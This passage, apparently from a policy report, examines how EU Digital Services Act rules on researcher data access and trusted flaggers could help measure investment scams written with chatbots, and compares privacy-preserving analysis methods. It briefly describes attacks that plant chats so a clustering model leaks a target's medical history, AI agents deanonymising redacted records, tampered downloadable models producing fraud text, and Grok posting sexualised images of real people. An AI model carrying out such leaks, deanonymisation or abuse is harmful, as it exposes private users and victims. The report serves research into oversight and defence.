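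The request avoids most of the difficulties that arise with ChatGPT. Google Search was already a designated service, AI Overviews are part of it, and Article 34 expressly covers media pluralism. The group asked how many people did something and did not ask for their identities. However, it was studying the effects of a company's product rather than misuse by criminals.

Accounts differ on whether AlgorithmWatch received the data. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September 2026 that the group was "already using" its vetted-researcher access. But in the press release they link to, AlgorithmWatch said only that it was requesting data. It had applied through the German coordinator, but the decision lay with Ireland, where Google has its EU base. Bruns reported that Weller said on 16 September that coordinators had not yet approved any application, which also conflicts with Vermeulen and Lemoine's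 account.

AlgorithmWatch had therefore almost certainly requested access but not received it by mid-September. It may have withdrawn its application. PPC Land reports that applicants withdrew six of the eight applications the German coordinator had received by the end of 2025, but does not say which ones.

The group had tried to get data about AI before. On 17 February 2024, when lawmakers had expected Article 40(4) to take effect, it submitted a request about chatbots and the coming European Parliament elections. The rules it needed were not in place until 20 months later, after the elections.

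### The scam question put to OpenAI

Suppose the Dutch criminologist who wanted Meta's moderation records now wants to know how often people in the EU use ChatGPT to write investment scams, and whether its safeguards stop them. OpenAI's records could help in several ways, and the company could object to each request on different grounds.

| Records requested | What they would show | What OpenAI might object |
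|---|---|---|
| Monthly number of accounts closed for investment scams | How much of this misuse OpenAI detects | It does not record investment scams separately and would have to create the figure |
| Scam requests that the model refused or a filter blocked | How the safeguards perform in real use | The records would teach scammers how to avoid the filters |
| Prompts and replies from closed accounts | How scammers use ChatGPT | They contain personal data, including details of victims |
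| A random sample of all conversations, sorted by purpose | How common scams are, including those OpenAI missed | Most of the people in the sample have done nothing wrong, and many conversations involve no search |

The request for a count of closed accounts is the easiest to defend because the count identifies nobody and reveals little about the filters. But the count would rise if OpenAI got better at catching scammers, even if the number of scammers stayed the same. Only the random sample would measure prevalence, and that request is the most likely to fail.

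As a compromise, the criminologist could ask OpenAI to have a model sort the conversations on OpenAI's servers and share only the totals. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers has shown that a model can do this with hundreds of thousands of conversations. OpenAI could repeat Meta's argument that Article 40 does not oblige it to create data. The regulator would then have to decide whether sorting existing conversations creates new data or is a safer way to share what OpenAI already has. The second view is more sensible, since the alternative is to show researchers the conversations themselves.

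Even if a request succeeded, researchers probably still couldn't get the scam messages that a gang generates with its own software through OpenAI's API, because the Commission designated ChatGPT, not the API.

### Public data when conversations are private

Article 40(12) is quicker and open to more people, but ChatGPT has far less public data than a social network. Vermeulen and Lemoine interpret the provision as a right to whatever anyone can access on ChatGPT's interface. That might include custom GPTs and conversations that users have made public. A journalist could use this access to look for custom GPTs that promote fake trading platforms, but not to read private chats. Bruns reports that companies and researchers still disagree about which data is public.

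ChatGPT's answers might also count as public themselves, because anyone can get one by asking. If so, researchers might have a right to send it questions automatically, just as the decision against X allows them to copy public posts. They could then measure its refusal rate without the usual risk of losing their accounts. This reading is untested, and OpenAI could reasonably object that an answer, unlike a public post, doesn't exist until someone asks for it.

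Anyone will be able to search ChatGPT's adverts, because Article 39 requires designated services to publish a searchable repository of the adverts they show. OpenAI began showing adverts in 31 European markets on 24 August 2026. According to PPC Land, the repository must include each advert's content, advertiser, dates, targeting and reach, and must keep this information for a year after the advert last appears.

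A fraud charity could use the repository to check whether fake funds are advertising on ChatGPT. It would also want the "context hints" that advertisers give OpenAI about which conversations suit their products, since a fake fund might ask to appear beside questions about pensions. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks OpenAI may contest having to disclose these hints. The repository would not expose scammers who use ChatGPT only to write their messages.

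### Grok inside X

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, comes under the DSA in a different way, through X. In January 2026 Grok had not itself been designated, but people could use it on X, a designated service, by opening a tab or tagging the @grok account in a post. That month, the account drew worldwide criticism for posting sexualised images of real people at users' request.

Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, concludes that Grok may well be a related system of X. Users can post Grok's images directly on X. xAI also bought X in March 2025 and set out to combine the two companies' data and models. In addition, the preamble to the EU's AI Act indicates that models embedded in designated services fall under the DSA's rules on risk. Yaşar acknowledges that the meaning of "related system" remains uncertain, especially for content that a platform generates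 itself.

The Commission seems to agree that the DSA covers Grok on X. It opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems on 26 January 2026, less than two weeks after Yaşar wrote. A Commission source also told Agence Europe that the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, "as Grok is" (Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). Opening an investigation does not settle the question, and X may dispute the point.

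Researchers' access would depend on where someone used Grok. When a user tags @grok in a public post, both the request and the image are visible, so Article 40(12) should cover them. To obtain requests made in the private tab on X, researchers would have to apply under Article 40(4), and the related-systems argument would have to succeed. The standalone Grok app is the hardest case because, although it may run the same model, a conversation there can take place entirely outside X. A researcher could justify asking about images that people post from the app to X, but hardly about everything else that people do in the app.

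### Models outside any designated service

Many generative models have no connection to a designated service. When the Commission added ChatGPT, the only other designated search engines were Google Search and Bing. Anthropic's Claude was not designated. Mast expects other chatbots with similar search functions to follow once they have enough users. Until they are designated, Article 40 gives researchers no right to their records, regardless of how much harm people do with them.

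A standalone image generator might never qualify, even with 45 million users in the EU. It does not search websites, so it does not meet the definition of a search engine. It could count as an online platform if its users published their images to one another there, but a tool that only returns a picture to the person who asked for it would probably fall outside both categories.

Downloadable models are even further from the DSA's reach. Although a website that distributes the files might be an online platform, its records would show who downloaded a model but not what they did with it. A scammer who runs a model on a private computer sends no prompts to any company, so a coordinator has no usage records to request. Yet tampered downloadable models produced nearly all the usable replies in the British institute's fraud tests.

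## Trusted flaggers and what their reports can show

Scammers who use a downloadable model still have to reach their victims, often through an advert or a post on a large platform. Trusted flaggers look for illegal content on these platforms. They are organisations, such as consumer groups and child-protection hotlines, that Digital Services Coordinators accredit under Article 22 of the DSA. A flagger sends the platform a notice that identifies a specific item and explains why it is illegal. The platform must prioritise the notice but decides for itself whether to remove the item.

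Coordinators had accredited 90 flaggers in 22 EU countries by 6 November 2026, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). A few are public bodies, including financial supervisors in Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal that flag scams.

A trusted flagger reports items it has already found and learns what the platform decided about them. Unlike a vetted researcher, it does not receive a dataset.

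| | Trusted flagger (Article 22) | Vetted researcher (Article 40(4)) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The coordinator in the applicant's own country | The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base |
| Who can apply | Organisations based in the EU | Members of a research organisation, in or outside the EU |
| How long it lasts | Indefinitely, unless the coordinator withdraws it | One project |
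| What the company receives | Notices about specific items | A formal demand for data |
| What the company sends back | A decision on each notice | The data |
| Example for a scam study | Reporting 300 adverts for a fake fund | Analysing all the adverts that Meta removed as scams |

An organisation can be both a trusted flagger and a research institution. Iscte, a university in Lisbon, is a flagger for scams and fraud, among other subjects, according to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Its researchers would still have to apply under Article 40 to see Meta's records. Flagger status also does not give a child-protection hotline a legal defence for testing image generators.

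### Accreditation and its costs

Applicants must show that they have expertise in a type of illegal content, are independent of online platforms, and work diligently, accurately and objectively. Once a coordinator accepts them, their status applies throughout the EU.

Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, studied what this involves in practice. In late 2025, they interviewed eight people from seven of the 46 organisations then accredited and analysed the organisations' websites. They then checked their findings at a 90-minute online workshop with people from five of the seven. The sample is small, and organisations with complaints may have been keener to take part. The researchers did not interview platforms or regulators. The study is therefore good evidence of the problems flaggers face, but not of how common each problem is.

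One organisation took six or seven months to become accredited, and its staff spent more than 200 hours on the application. Applicants had to supply financial and organisational details, prove their legal and language skills, and define their area of expertise. Their notices get priority only within that area, so a charity accredited for scams could not use its status to report a fake intimate image.

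The DSA provides no money for this work. Interviewees described flagging as an extra task, which one organisation gave to "whoever has time". One interviewee knew of organisations that had not applied because the work was unpaid. The French charity e-Enfance, which runs a helpline for young people, spends 60 to 75 minutes on each report (e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025*). At that rate, the 1,946 notices it sent as a trusted flagger in 2025 would have taken at least 1,900 hours.

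Platforms could fund trusted flaggers, but that might compromise the flaggers' independence. One interviewee said applicants had to show they received no or only negligible platform funding. According to Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, the European Commission's draft guidelines are more relaxed and describe such support as "not, in itself, incompatible" with independence. e-Enfance proposes a European fund paid for by the largest platforms and search engines, which already pay an annual fee towards the cost of their supervision. This would be better than direct payments because a platform could not punish a critical flagger by cutting its grant. But e-Enfance also wants funding to depend partly on how many reports each flagger sends, which could reward flaggers for sending more reports rather than careful ones.

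The lack of funding probably affects which harms flaggers report. Clients pay anti-piracy firms to find illegal copies, but nobody pays a charity to look for fake pension funds. Euroconsumers complains that consumer organisations make up only a small share of flaggers.

A coordinator can suspend or revoke the status of a flagger whose notices are imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported. Before revoking it, the coordinator must investigate and let the flagger respond. Flaggers must publish annual reports on the notices they sent and what the platforms did about them.

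### What priority means in practice

Article 22 requires platforms to decide on flaggers' notices "without undue delay", but sets no deadline. It also leaves each platform to design its own reporting channel. e-Enfance sorted the channels it had used into six levels.

| Level | Channel | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dedicated portal where flaggers can track their notices | Meta, TikTok, Discord, eBay |
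| 2 | A dedicated form or email address, without tracking | Snapchat, Google, Telegram, WhatsApp |
| 3 | A general contact point, with no guarantee of priority | Shein |
| 4 | A general form or email address that mentions trusted flaggers, without tracking | X, Pinterest, Roblox, Reddit |
| 5 | A general form or email address that does not mention them | Temu, Twitch, CapCut |
| 6 | No working channel | Several smaller sites |

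A better channel did not always lead to more removals. Discord, with a level 1 portal, removed 20 of the 44 items that e-Enfance reported, while Telegram, at level 2, removed 29 of 36. TikTok removed 845 of 1,021. X replied to all 65 notices but removed only 15 items, which shows why e-Enfance argues that a high response rate is not enough. These rates are not a fair way to rank the platforms because the charity may have reported different kinds of content to each.

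Even the best channels can be slow to use. One interviewee told Sekwenz and colleagues that Meta accepts only 20 links at a time, whereas the interviewee's organisation used to report by email. Another described a platform that accepts ten links at a time through a page that expires after an hour. Such limits suit a flagger reporting a single abusive post, but not one who has found thousands of adverts generated by a scammer's software.

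X offered some trusted flaggers no working channel. In March 2025, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, and its Romanian member ApTI filed a complaint about X's online forms (EDRi, 2025). In every language they tested except English, the ordinary form directed trusted flaggers to a form for law enforcement, which rejected whatever they entered. The groups had warned X more than a month earlier. X began correcting the forms within hours of the complaint, so the fault was evidently easy to fix.

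Google pioneered trusted flagging at YouTube, but the German consumer federation vzbv told heise online, a technology news site, that Google's handling of its reports did not comply with the DSA. The federation also said Facebook took seven days to act on a fake animal sanctuary selling cheap imported goods as handmade.

### Voluntary schemes and the draft guidelines

Platforms were working with favoured flaggers long before the DSA. Radel-Cormann (2026), in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*, reports that a study the European Commission published in May 2026 identified 47 voluntary schemes. Platforms ran 31, civil society groups 12 and government organisations 4. The schemes often chose flaggers by reputation and most commonly covered intellectual property, online violence and the protection of minors.

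A platform that runs its own flagger program chooses the members. YouTube, for example, decides who joins its Priority Flagger Program and can remove them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Digital Services Act*. Under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, a coordinator makes that decision, so a platform cannot on its own remove a flagger whose findings it dislikes.

Voluntary schemes can still cover content that breaks a platform's rules without being illegal, which DSA notices cannot. One organisation told Sekwenz and colleagues that platform policies filled some gaps in EU law. A company can also start a voluntary scheme for a service that Article 22 does not cover, such as a chatbot.

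The Commission published draft guidelines on Article 22 alongside the study. They would introduce a common application form and advise platforms on how to receive and process notices, but they will not be binding even in their final form. The consultation closed on 10 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version in the second half of the year. It had not done so by 18 November, when Jahangir still described the text as a draft.

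The most useful part of the draft guidelines for researchers is a template for flaggers' annual reports. According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers*, flaggers would use it to state, for each notice, which law the content allegedly broke, whether the platform disputed the notice, and what action the platform took. Flaggers now report their results in different ways, so their removal rates are hard to compare.

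### Over-removal and state influence

The main objection to trusted flaggers is that platforms may remove legal content because a notice looks official. EDRi's *Trusted Flaggers guide for designation* (2023) advised coordinators not to accredit copyright holders or law enforcement agencies. EDRi argued that copyright holders have a long history of false claims and little to lose from a wrongful removal, and that police flaggers would in effect act as judges. Coordinators have nevertheless accredited many copyright organisations, though they had not accredited any law enforcement body by November 2026.

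A government agency that is a trusted flagger could get content removed with a notice instead of a formal order under Article 9 of the DSA. It would then avoid the judicial oversight and public reporting that come with such orders, according to the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human rights groups. The digital rights group EFF also warns that platforms may treat police notices as if they were removal orders.

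The draft guidelines address this by advising coordinators not to accredit authorities that can issue removal orders. They make an exception for a department that cannot issue such orders and has enough autonomy from the rest of the authority. The Global Network Initiative objects that the draft does not define how much autonomy is enough. It adds that a police unit that cannot issue orders may still be investigating the person whose post it reports.

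A Commission proposal of 27 October 2026 would test this rule. It would have Frontex, the EU's border agency, monitor public posts about migration and apply to become a trusted flagger. Frontex could also ask national authorities to issue removal orders or to demand information about users. Jahangir reports that 28 rights organisations want the Commission to withdraw the plan. The proposal may comply with the wording of the draft guidelines, since Frontex would request orders rather than issue them. But a platform that receives a notice from Frontex would know that an order might follow, which is the confusion the guidelines are meant to prevent. The monitoring would also cover disinformation, much of which is legal and therefore outside a trusted flagger's remit.

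The main safeguard is that platforms must assess each notice themselves. e-Enfance's figures suggest that they often refuse to act, since X left up more than three quarters of what the charity reported. But this is weak reassurance about state flaggers, which, unlike a children's charity, may be able to threaten a platform with an order. A high removal rate could mean that the flagger is accurate or that the platform no longer checks its notices, and only an independent review of the removed items would show which.

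Over-removal is a smaller risk for investment scams than for political speech, because a financial supervisor can check whether a firm has a licence, and an advert for a fake fund has little value as free expression. A platform could still wrongly remove a victim's post that reproduces the scam as a warning, but excluding every public body would mean losing some of the best-informed fraud flaggers. The Global Network Initiative makes the more proportionate proposal to bar law enforcement, make other state flaggers reapply every two years, and publish how often platforms accept notices from state and non-state flaggers.

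State pressure can also fall on flaggers: heise online notes that two activists from HateAid, a German flagger, have faced US sanctions.

### Chatbots and unpublished output

Article 22 applies only to online platforms, which disseminate users' content to the public. Because ChatGPT is designated as a search engine, OpenAI probably has no duty to prioritize trusted flaggers' reports about it, except perhaps those about custom GPTs.

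OpenAI offers users a web form for reporting illegal content, as Article 16 of the DSA requires of services that store users' information. It has a separate portal for public authorities, which need a government credential to open an account. Its help page on the DSA lists no channel for trusted flaggers. That would put ChatGPT at level 5 on e-Enfance's scale, although OpenAI would not be breaking Article 22 if the article does not apply. A fraud charity can fill in the form like anyone else. A financial supervisor might be able to use the government portal, but it would then be reporting as a public authority rather than a trusted flagger.

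Trusted flaggers can't see most of ChatGPT's output, so they can't report it. Whether Article 22 of the Digital Services Act helps against a scam written with ChatGPT depends on where the scammer puts the text.

| Where the scam text appears | Can a flagger find it? | Does Article 22 give the notice priority? |
|---|---|---|
| A private conversation with ChatGPT | No | No |
| A custom GPT that anyone can open | Yes | Only if custom GPTs count as an online platform |
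| A private message to a victim | Only if someone passes it on | No |
| A public post by the @grok account on X | Yes | Yes, from X |
| An advert on Facebook | Yes | Yes, from Meta |

Private messages are a large gap in trusted flaggers' reports. e-Enfance made 4,150 removal requests in 2025, and 2,199 of them concerned content shared through private messaging services, which handled the requests under their own procedures. Investment scammers also use private group chats. OpenAI, for example, has described staged conversations among fake investors. The flagger sees only the advert that may have brought the victim to the group.

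Flaggers are better placed to report AI-generated content that appears in public. After Grok produced sexualised images of real people on X, the EU's digital regulators stressed the "essential role" of trusted flaggers and civil society in enforcement (MLex, *Co-ordinated action needed on AI chatbot risks, EU digital regulators say*, 2026). A flagger could ask X to remove such an image, but Article 22 would not oblige xAI to change the model that made it.

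A lab could set up its own flagging scheme without waiting for the law to change. Radel-Cormann describes voluntary schemes run by Google, Meta, Snapchat and the French gaming site JeuxVideo.com. Google and Meta also develop generative models, but none of the descriptions mentions a chatbot.

Such a scheme could be useful for studying scams. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp. A fraud charity could likewise send OpenAI the text of scam messages that victims had received, and OpenAI could search its records for the conversations that produced them. If OpenAI reported a match, the charity would learn that ChatGPT had written the message, which is almost impossible to establish from the text alone. The lack of a match would prove less, since the scammer might have edited the text or used another model.

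### What flags can and cannot measure

The best available example for investment scams is the work of Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organisation that tracks disinformation and online fraud. Between April and December 2025, it sent Meta 1,468 reports about 26,255 Facebook pages, according to its *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* (2026). Meta removed the pages and about 5.9 million adverts, mostly for fraudulent shops and investments, illegal gambling and banned medical products.

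These reports are good evidence of how scams work. One group of adverts promised hundreds of USDT, a cryptocurrency, per day for a small deposit. Investors could rise through "VIP levels" and earn commission by recruiting others. Debunk.org's 182 reports on this scheme led Meta to remove 3,799 pages and 72,005 adverts.

Another scheme targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as Interpol or other authorities, offered a refund, and demanded fees before paying it. Adverts often ran for only 6 to 15 hours, while Meta took an average of 75.4 hours to decide on Debunk.org's reports. Many adverts had therefore probably ended before Meta acted, although removing the pages could have stopped the scammers from reusing them.

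Researchers can also use flaggers' records to test how platforms respond, because the flagger knows what it sent and when. HateAid did this in *Rights without reach* (2025). Between April 2024 and July 2025, it reported illegal content to very large platforms, then pursued complaints and out-of-court settlements. It found serious deficiencies in how the platforms applied the rules. HateAid became a trusted flagger only in June 2025, so its results provide little evidence about priority treatment. A researcher could measure that treatment by sending similar notices through the ordinary and priority channels and comparing response times.

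Meta acted on 99.8% of Debunk.org's reports, but Meta's Instagram removed only 55.5% of the items that e-Enfance reported. The type of content probably explains much of the difference. Debunk.org reported networks of adverts for obvious frauds, while e-Enfance often reported harassment, which a moderator may not recognise without knowing the people involved. Both figures cover only what these organisations reported, so they don't measure Meta's removal rate for illegal content in general, and they leave out scams that nobody flagged.

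Some of the totals are also less informative than they look:

- **Reports.** Debunk.org's reports covered an average of 18 pages each, close to the limit of 20 links that another flagger described. The number of reports may therefore depend as much on Meta's form as on the number of scams.
- **Reach.** Debunk.org estimates that adverts for one gambling game reached 1.169 billion users across Europe, more than twice the population of the EU. The estimate counts a person again for each advert they saw. Debunk.org warns that its figures for reach are only indicative.
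- **Response times.** Flaggers at the workshop that Sekwenz and colleagues held could not agree whether to start the clock when they send a notice or when the platform acknowledges it.

The EU's public database of moderation decisions does not solve these problems. Platforms must file a "statement of reasons" there when they restrict content. One flagger that had sent dozens of reports told Sekwenz and colleagues that perhaps fewer than ten appeared in the database. Interviewees suspected that platforms were recording some removals as breaches of their own rules rather than as illegal content. When a form limits the number of links, flaggers sometimes paste the rest into a comment box, and they feared that these links never reached the database. Rejected notices would not appear there either, because the platform has restricted nothing. A researcher who relied on the database would therefore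 underestimate how much flaggers do and could not calculate how often platforms reject their notices.

More complete records still would not show how common scams are, because flaggers do not choose their cases at random. Debunk.org searched Meta's public advert library, so it could not find scams in private groups or on TikTok. Greece Fact Check's *Trusted Flagger Report 2025* (2026) covers 4,177 links that the organisation reported to Meta, almost all of which led to financial and medical scams. That proportion reflects where the organisation looked, so it does not mean that most illegal content on Facebook is fraud. A rise in a flagger's reports might mean only that it had hired someone or bought better software. According to Euroconsumers, flaggers also send only about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive.

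A researcher could estimate how common scam adverts are by checking each advert in a random sample from an advert library, but this usually would not show whether a chatbot wrote them. Sampling may become easier because the Commission has committed to draft guidelines on how companies should structure these libraries, a commitment that the European Board for Digital Services (2026) welcomed in November 2026.

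Debunk.org identified deepfakes of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo in gambling adverts by looking for visual flaws and comparing the adverts with real footage, but a written sales pitch offers no such clues of AI use. In the investment adverts, AI appeared mostly as a selling point, in promises of profits from "AI trading bots". Debunk.org did not count how many adverts scammers had made with AI. Flags also cannot show how often a chatbot's safeguards work, because a scam that the chatbot refused to write may never become an advert, or may appear anyway because a person or another model wrote it.

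Flags may be most valuable as a starting point for a request under Article 40. The Dutch criminologist could ask for Meta's records on only the 3,799 pages from the cryptocurrency scheme, including when each page began advertising and when users first complained about it. This would be much easier to justify as proportionate than a request for all of Meta's fraud records. The records would show how long Meta left the adverts running after the first complaint, which Debunk.org could not see from outside.

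## Studying real conversations without exposing users

Trusted flaggers see only what scammers publish. To learn how often people ask a chatbot to write a scam, researchers need evidence from private conversations, and nearly all the people in those conversations have done nothing wrong. Several methods provide that evidence while protecting users' privacy, but the most protective ones also tend to obscure the rare cases that misuse researchers are looking for.

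### Why removing names is not enough

People describe their problems to a chatbot in full sentences, paste in documents and return for months. According to *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the file a user exports from ChatGPT can contain a name, phone number and email address, every prompt and reply with its date, and uploaded PDFs and images. A scammer's chats may also contain details of victims who never agreed to the chatbot's terms.

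Details in a conversation can still identify a user after names are deleted. In 2006, AOL published search logs with each username replaced by a code. According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, one person's searches mentioned numb fingers, a local landscaper, a surname and a named housing development. Journalists identified users by reading such searches in sequence.

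That kind of detective work used to take hours per person, but AI agents that search the web can now do it with little human effort. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied interviews with scientists from a dataset that Anthropic had made public. Widely available models linked 6 of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the person interviewed. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched pseudonymous accounts whose owners they already knew. Their best method found 68% of the matches, with 90% of its answers correct, while the best older method found almost none.

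Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents could also trace some redacted chat records to specific people by checking small clues against public sources.

Scientists and frequent online posters leave more public traces than most people, so these success rates would probably be lower for ordinary users. But nobody can take back a dataset once others have downloaded it, and the tools for attacking it will improve.

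### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Suppose a lab holds 10 million chats and one in 20,000 concerns an investment scam. The true number of scam chats is then 500. (The rate is invented, since no outsider knows the real one.)

The simplest approach is to read a random sample. If one chat in 20,000 involves a scam, the chance that a sample of 10,000 contains none is (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000, or about 61%. A researcher who found none could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that scams make up less than about one chat in 3,300, a limit about six times the true rate. Estimating the rate to within about 20% would take nearly two million chats.

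A detector can search all 10 million chats. Suppose it performs very well, catching 90% of scams and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other chats.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam chats | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Other chats | about 10,000 | about 9,989,500 | 9,999,500 |

Only about 4% of the flagged chats are real scams. The researcher could estimate the number of scams without reading any chats by subtracting the expected false alarms, but a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate would ruin the estimate. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.11% of other chats instead of 0.10%, there would be 1,000 more false alarms, twice the number of real scams.

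Someone therefore has to read some of the flagged chats. A random 1,000 would contain about 43 scams, enough to estimate that the full set of flagged chats contains between 320 and 580. The researcher would have read more than 950 chats that had nothing to do with scams, and would still need to find out how many scams the detector had missed.

A second, more careful model could check the flags first. If it accepted all the real scams and 1% of the false alarms, about 100 false alarms would remain and most of the remaining flags would be correct. But someone would again have to compare the model's decisions with the texts to establish that 1% figure.

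The main methods differ in whether they allow this reading.

| Method | What researchers see | Whom users must trust | What a scam study loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters with minimum sizes | Descriptions of large groups of chats | The lab, and the models that strip out private details | Small groups, and the means to check a label |
| Differential privacy | Totals and summaries with random noise | The lab, unless secure hardware hides the raw chats from it | Small counts and rare topics |
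| Secure environment | Results, or the chats themselves, on a system they cannot copy from | The operator, and any researchers who may read | Time, and evidence that others can inspect |
| Donated chats | Volunteers' histories | The research team | Scammers, who have no reason to volunteer |
| Public collections | Full texts | Everyone who downloads them | A representative sample |

### Clusters with minimum sizes

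Anthropic Insights, the tool that sorted chats in the company's pilot with outside researchers, began as Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

1. A model reads each chat and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers into clusters.
3. The system discards any cluster with too few chats or too few accounts.
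4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

In a test on 19,476 invented chats, Clio assigned 94% to the correct category. An audit of 5,000 real chats found no private information in the final clusters. Processing 100,000 chats cost about $49, so processing 10 million might cost around $5,000.

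Even a run that large would probably miss the scams because of the minimum cluster sizes. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a video that gives a goal of at least 1,000 users per cluster. The 500 scam chats can come from at most 500 users, so they would disappear or end up in a broader cluster. Tamkin and coauthors acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour.

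Anthropic's own safety staff work without this restriction. They run the tool without the minimum sizes or the final privacy check and can trace the results to accounts. A few authorised employees may then read flagged chats. Staff used this process to find a network of automated accounts that was producing spam for search engines, although no single chat broke the rules. Anthropic can therefore read the chats needed to estimate prevalence, but outside researchers cannot.

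Cluster sizes are also a poor measure of prevalence. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that about 10% of chats cover several topics but count towards only one. It recommends measuring prevalence with fixed-answer questions instead. These avoid shifting clusters, but a yes-or-no question about scams makes the tool the same as the detector described above, with the same false alarms.

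The privacy protection is disputed. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to attack the pilot's results. They identified no users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success attacking a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. They planted chats designed to be clustered with a target's chat and make the system reveal that chat's contents. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic target chats, and almost everything they extracted was correct. The attack worked less often as the number of chats grew, but the model that checks for privacy leaks missed major ones.

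Anthropic considers planted chats impractical, because an attacker would not know a study's dates or questions in advance and the chats would have to be picked in the random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have that information. But sampling is still a strong defence. If a study drew one chat in 1,000, an attacker who needed 49 planted chats in the sample would have to send about 49,000, and the victim's chat would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled. The experiment shows a flaw in the design, but the risk to any one user in a large study is small. The risk would grow if a lab let researchers study a narrow group, because the lab would then sample a larger share of that group's chats.

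### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces trust in a model's discretion with a mathematical limit. A method has this property if its results would be almost equally likely whether or not any one record was in the data. Formally, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E, the method M must satisfy:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

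The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much one record can change the likelihood of a result, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The term δ (delta) allows a small chance of exceeding that limit. With ε at 1 and δ at zero, including one record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

A common way to meet the limit is to add random "Laplace" noise to each count. The scale of the noise is the largest change that one protected unit can make to the count, divided by ε, and the standard deviation is √2 times that scale. If the unit is a single chat and ε is 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4, which hardly affects a count of 500.

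But one person may have many chats, and protecting a single chat does not hide a habit that appears in all of them. If the unit of protection is a user who may contribute up to 100 chats, the standard deviation of the noise rises to about 141. A true count of 500 would then be reported as between 200 and 800 about 95% of the time. Monthly figures would be useless, because the standard deviation would be more than three times the average of 42 scams a month, and some monthly counts would be negative.

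A researcher could instead count accounts that wrote at least one scam. Each user can change that total by only one, so the noise falls back to 1.4, but a gang's busiest account then counts the same as the account of someone who tried once. A compromise is to count at most five chats per user, which gives noise of about 7 and undercounts the heaviest users.

None of this corrects the detector's mistakes. Its total of 10,450 flags is already about 21 times the number of scams, and noise of 141 makes little difference to that total.

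*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a differentially private alternative to Clio built by Google researchers. The system adds noise when it forms clusters of chats and again when it measures the clusters' sizes. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled chat, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes each cluster's summary from the most common keywords without seeing any chats, so an instruction planted in a chat cannot make it repeat a victim's words.

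This protection makes the summaries less complete. At the weakest privacy setting, they covered 72% of the topics that a non-private version found. At the strongest, they covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues suspected that the method systematically left out certain kinds of conversation but could not tell which. Rare misuse seems likely to be one of them. Their guarantee also covers only single chats, and they left protecting all of a user's chats together as an open problem.

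Common uses are much more likely to remain in the results. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million chats in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. They reported about 800 clusters with a total privacy budget of at most 0.04, and no person looked at an image or a prompt. But they excluded chats with an unclear purpose or outside their five categories, and dropped clusters of fewer than 50 chats. The study was not designed to find misuse, and a fake fund's logo could easily have been classified as ordinary marketing.

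### Secure environments

Differential privacy limits what the published results reveal, but the lab may still hold the raw chats. Secure hardware can keep those chats from the lab's own analysts. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a user's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of permitted processing steps. A key service inside protected hardware unlocks the data only for approved software. That software can include a language model that classifies each text, and only noisy totals leave the system.

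Google publishes the code and logs the approved versions, so outsiders can check the privacy rules without Google's cooperation. Users still have to trust that the hardware maker is not colluding with Google. Cheu and colleagues add that timing and patterns of memory use could leak information, and that the privacy guarantee covers each upload separately, not everything a person sends. For a scam study, the larger problem is that nobody can read a flagged text. The public rules also don't have to specify how the model classifies each upload, so an outsider could confirm that a total protected users' privacy but not that it was accurate.

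Another kind of secure environment lets approved researchers in, as the DSA's rules on sensitive data allow. They could read 1,000 flagged chats there and take out only the totals. This is the most promising option for the scam question, because researchers can do the reading that the calculation requires on a lab's own records. But users must accept that a few vetted strangers may see their chats.

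It can also be slow, as the European Commission found when it tested ways of anonymising Google's search data. Its experts asked for data on 11 February 2026 and could not use it properly until 8 April, PPC Land reports. At one point Google said the environment had reached its maximum number of accounts. Google replied that it had not built the environment for privacy testing and that its own outside experts had used it without difficulty. A university team would be less able than the Commission to demand faster access.

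### Donated chats and public collections

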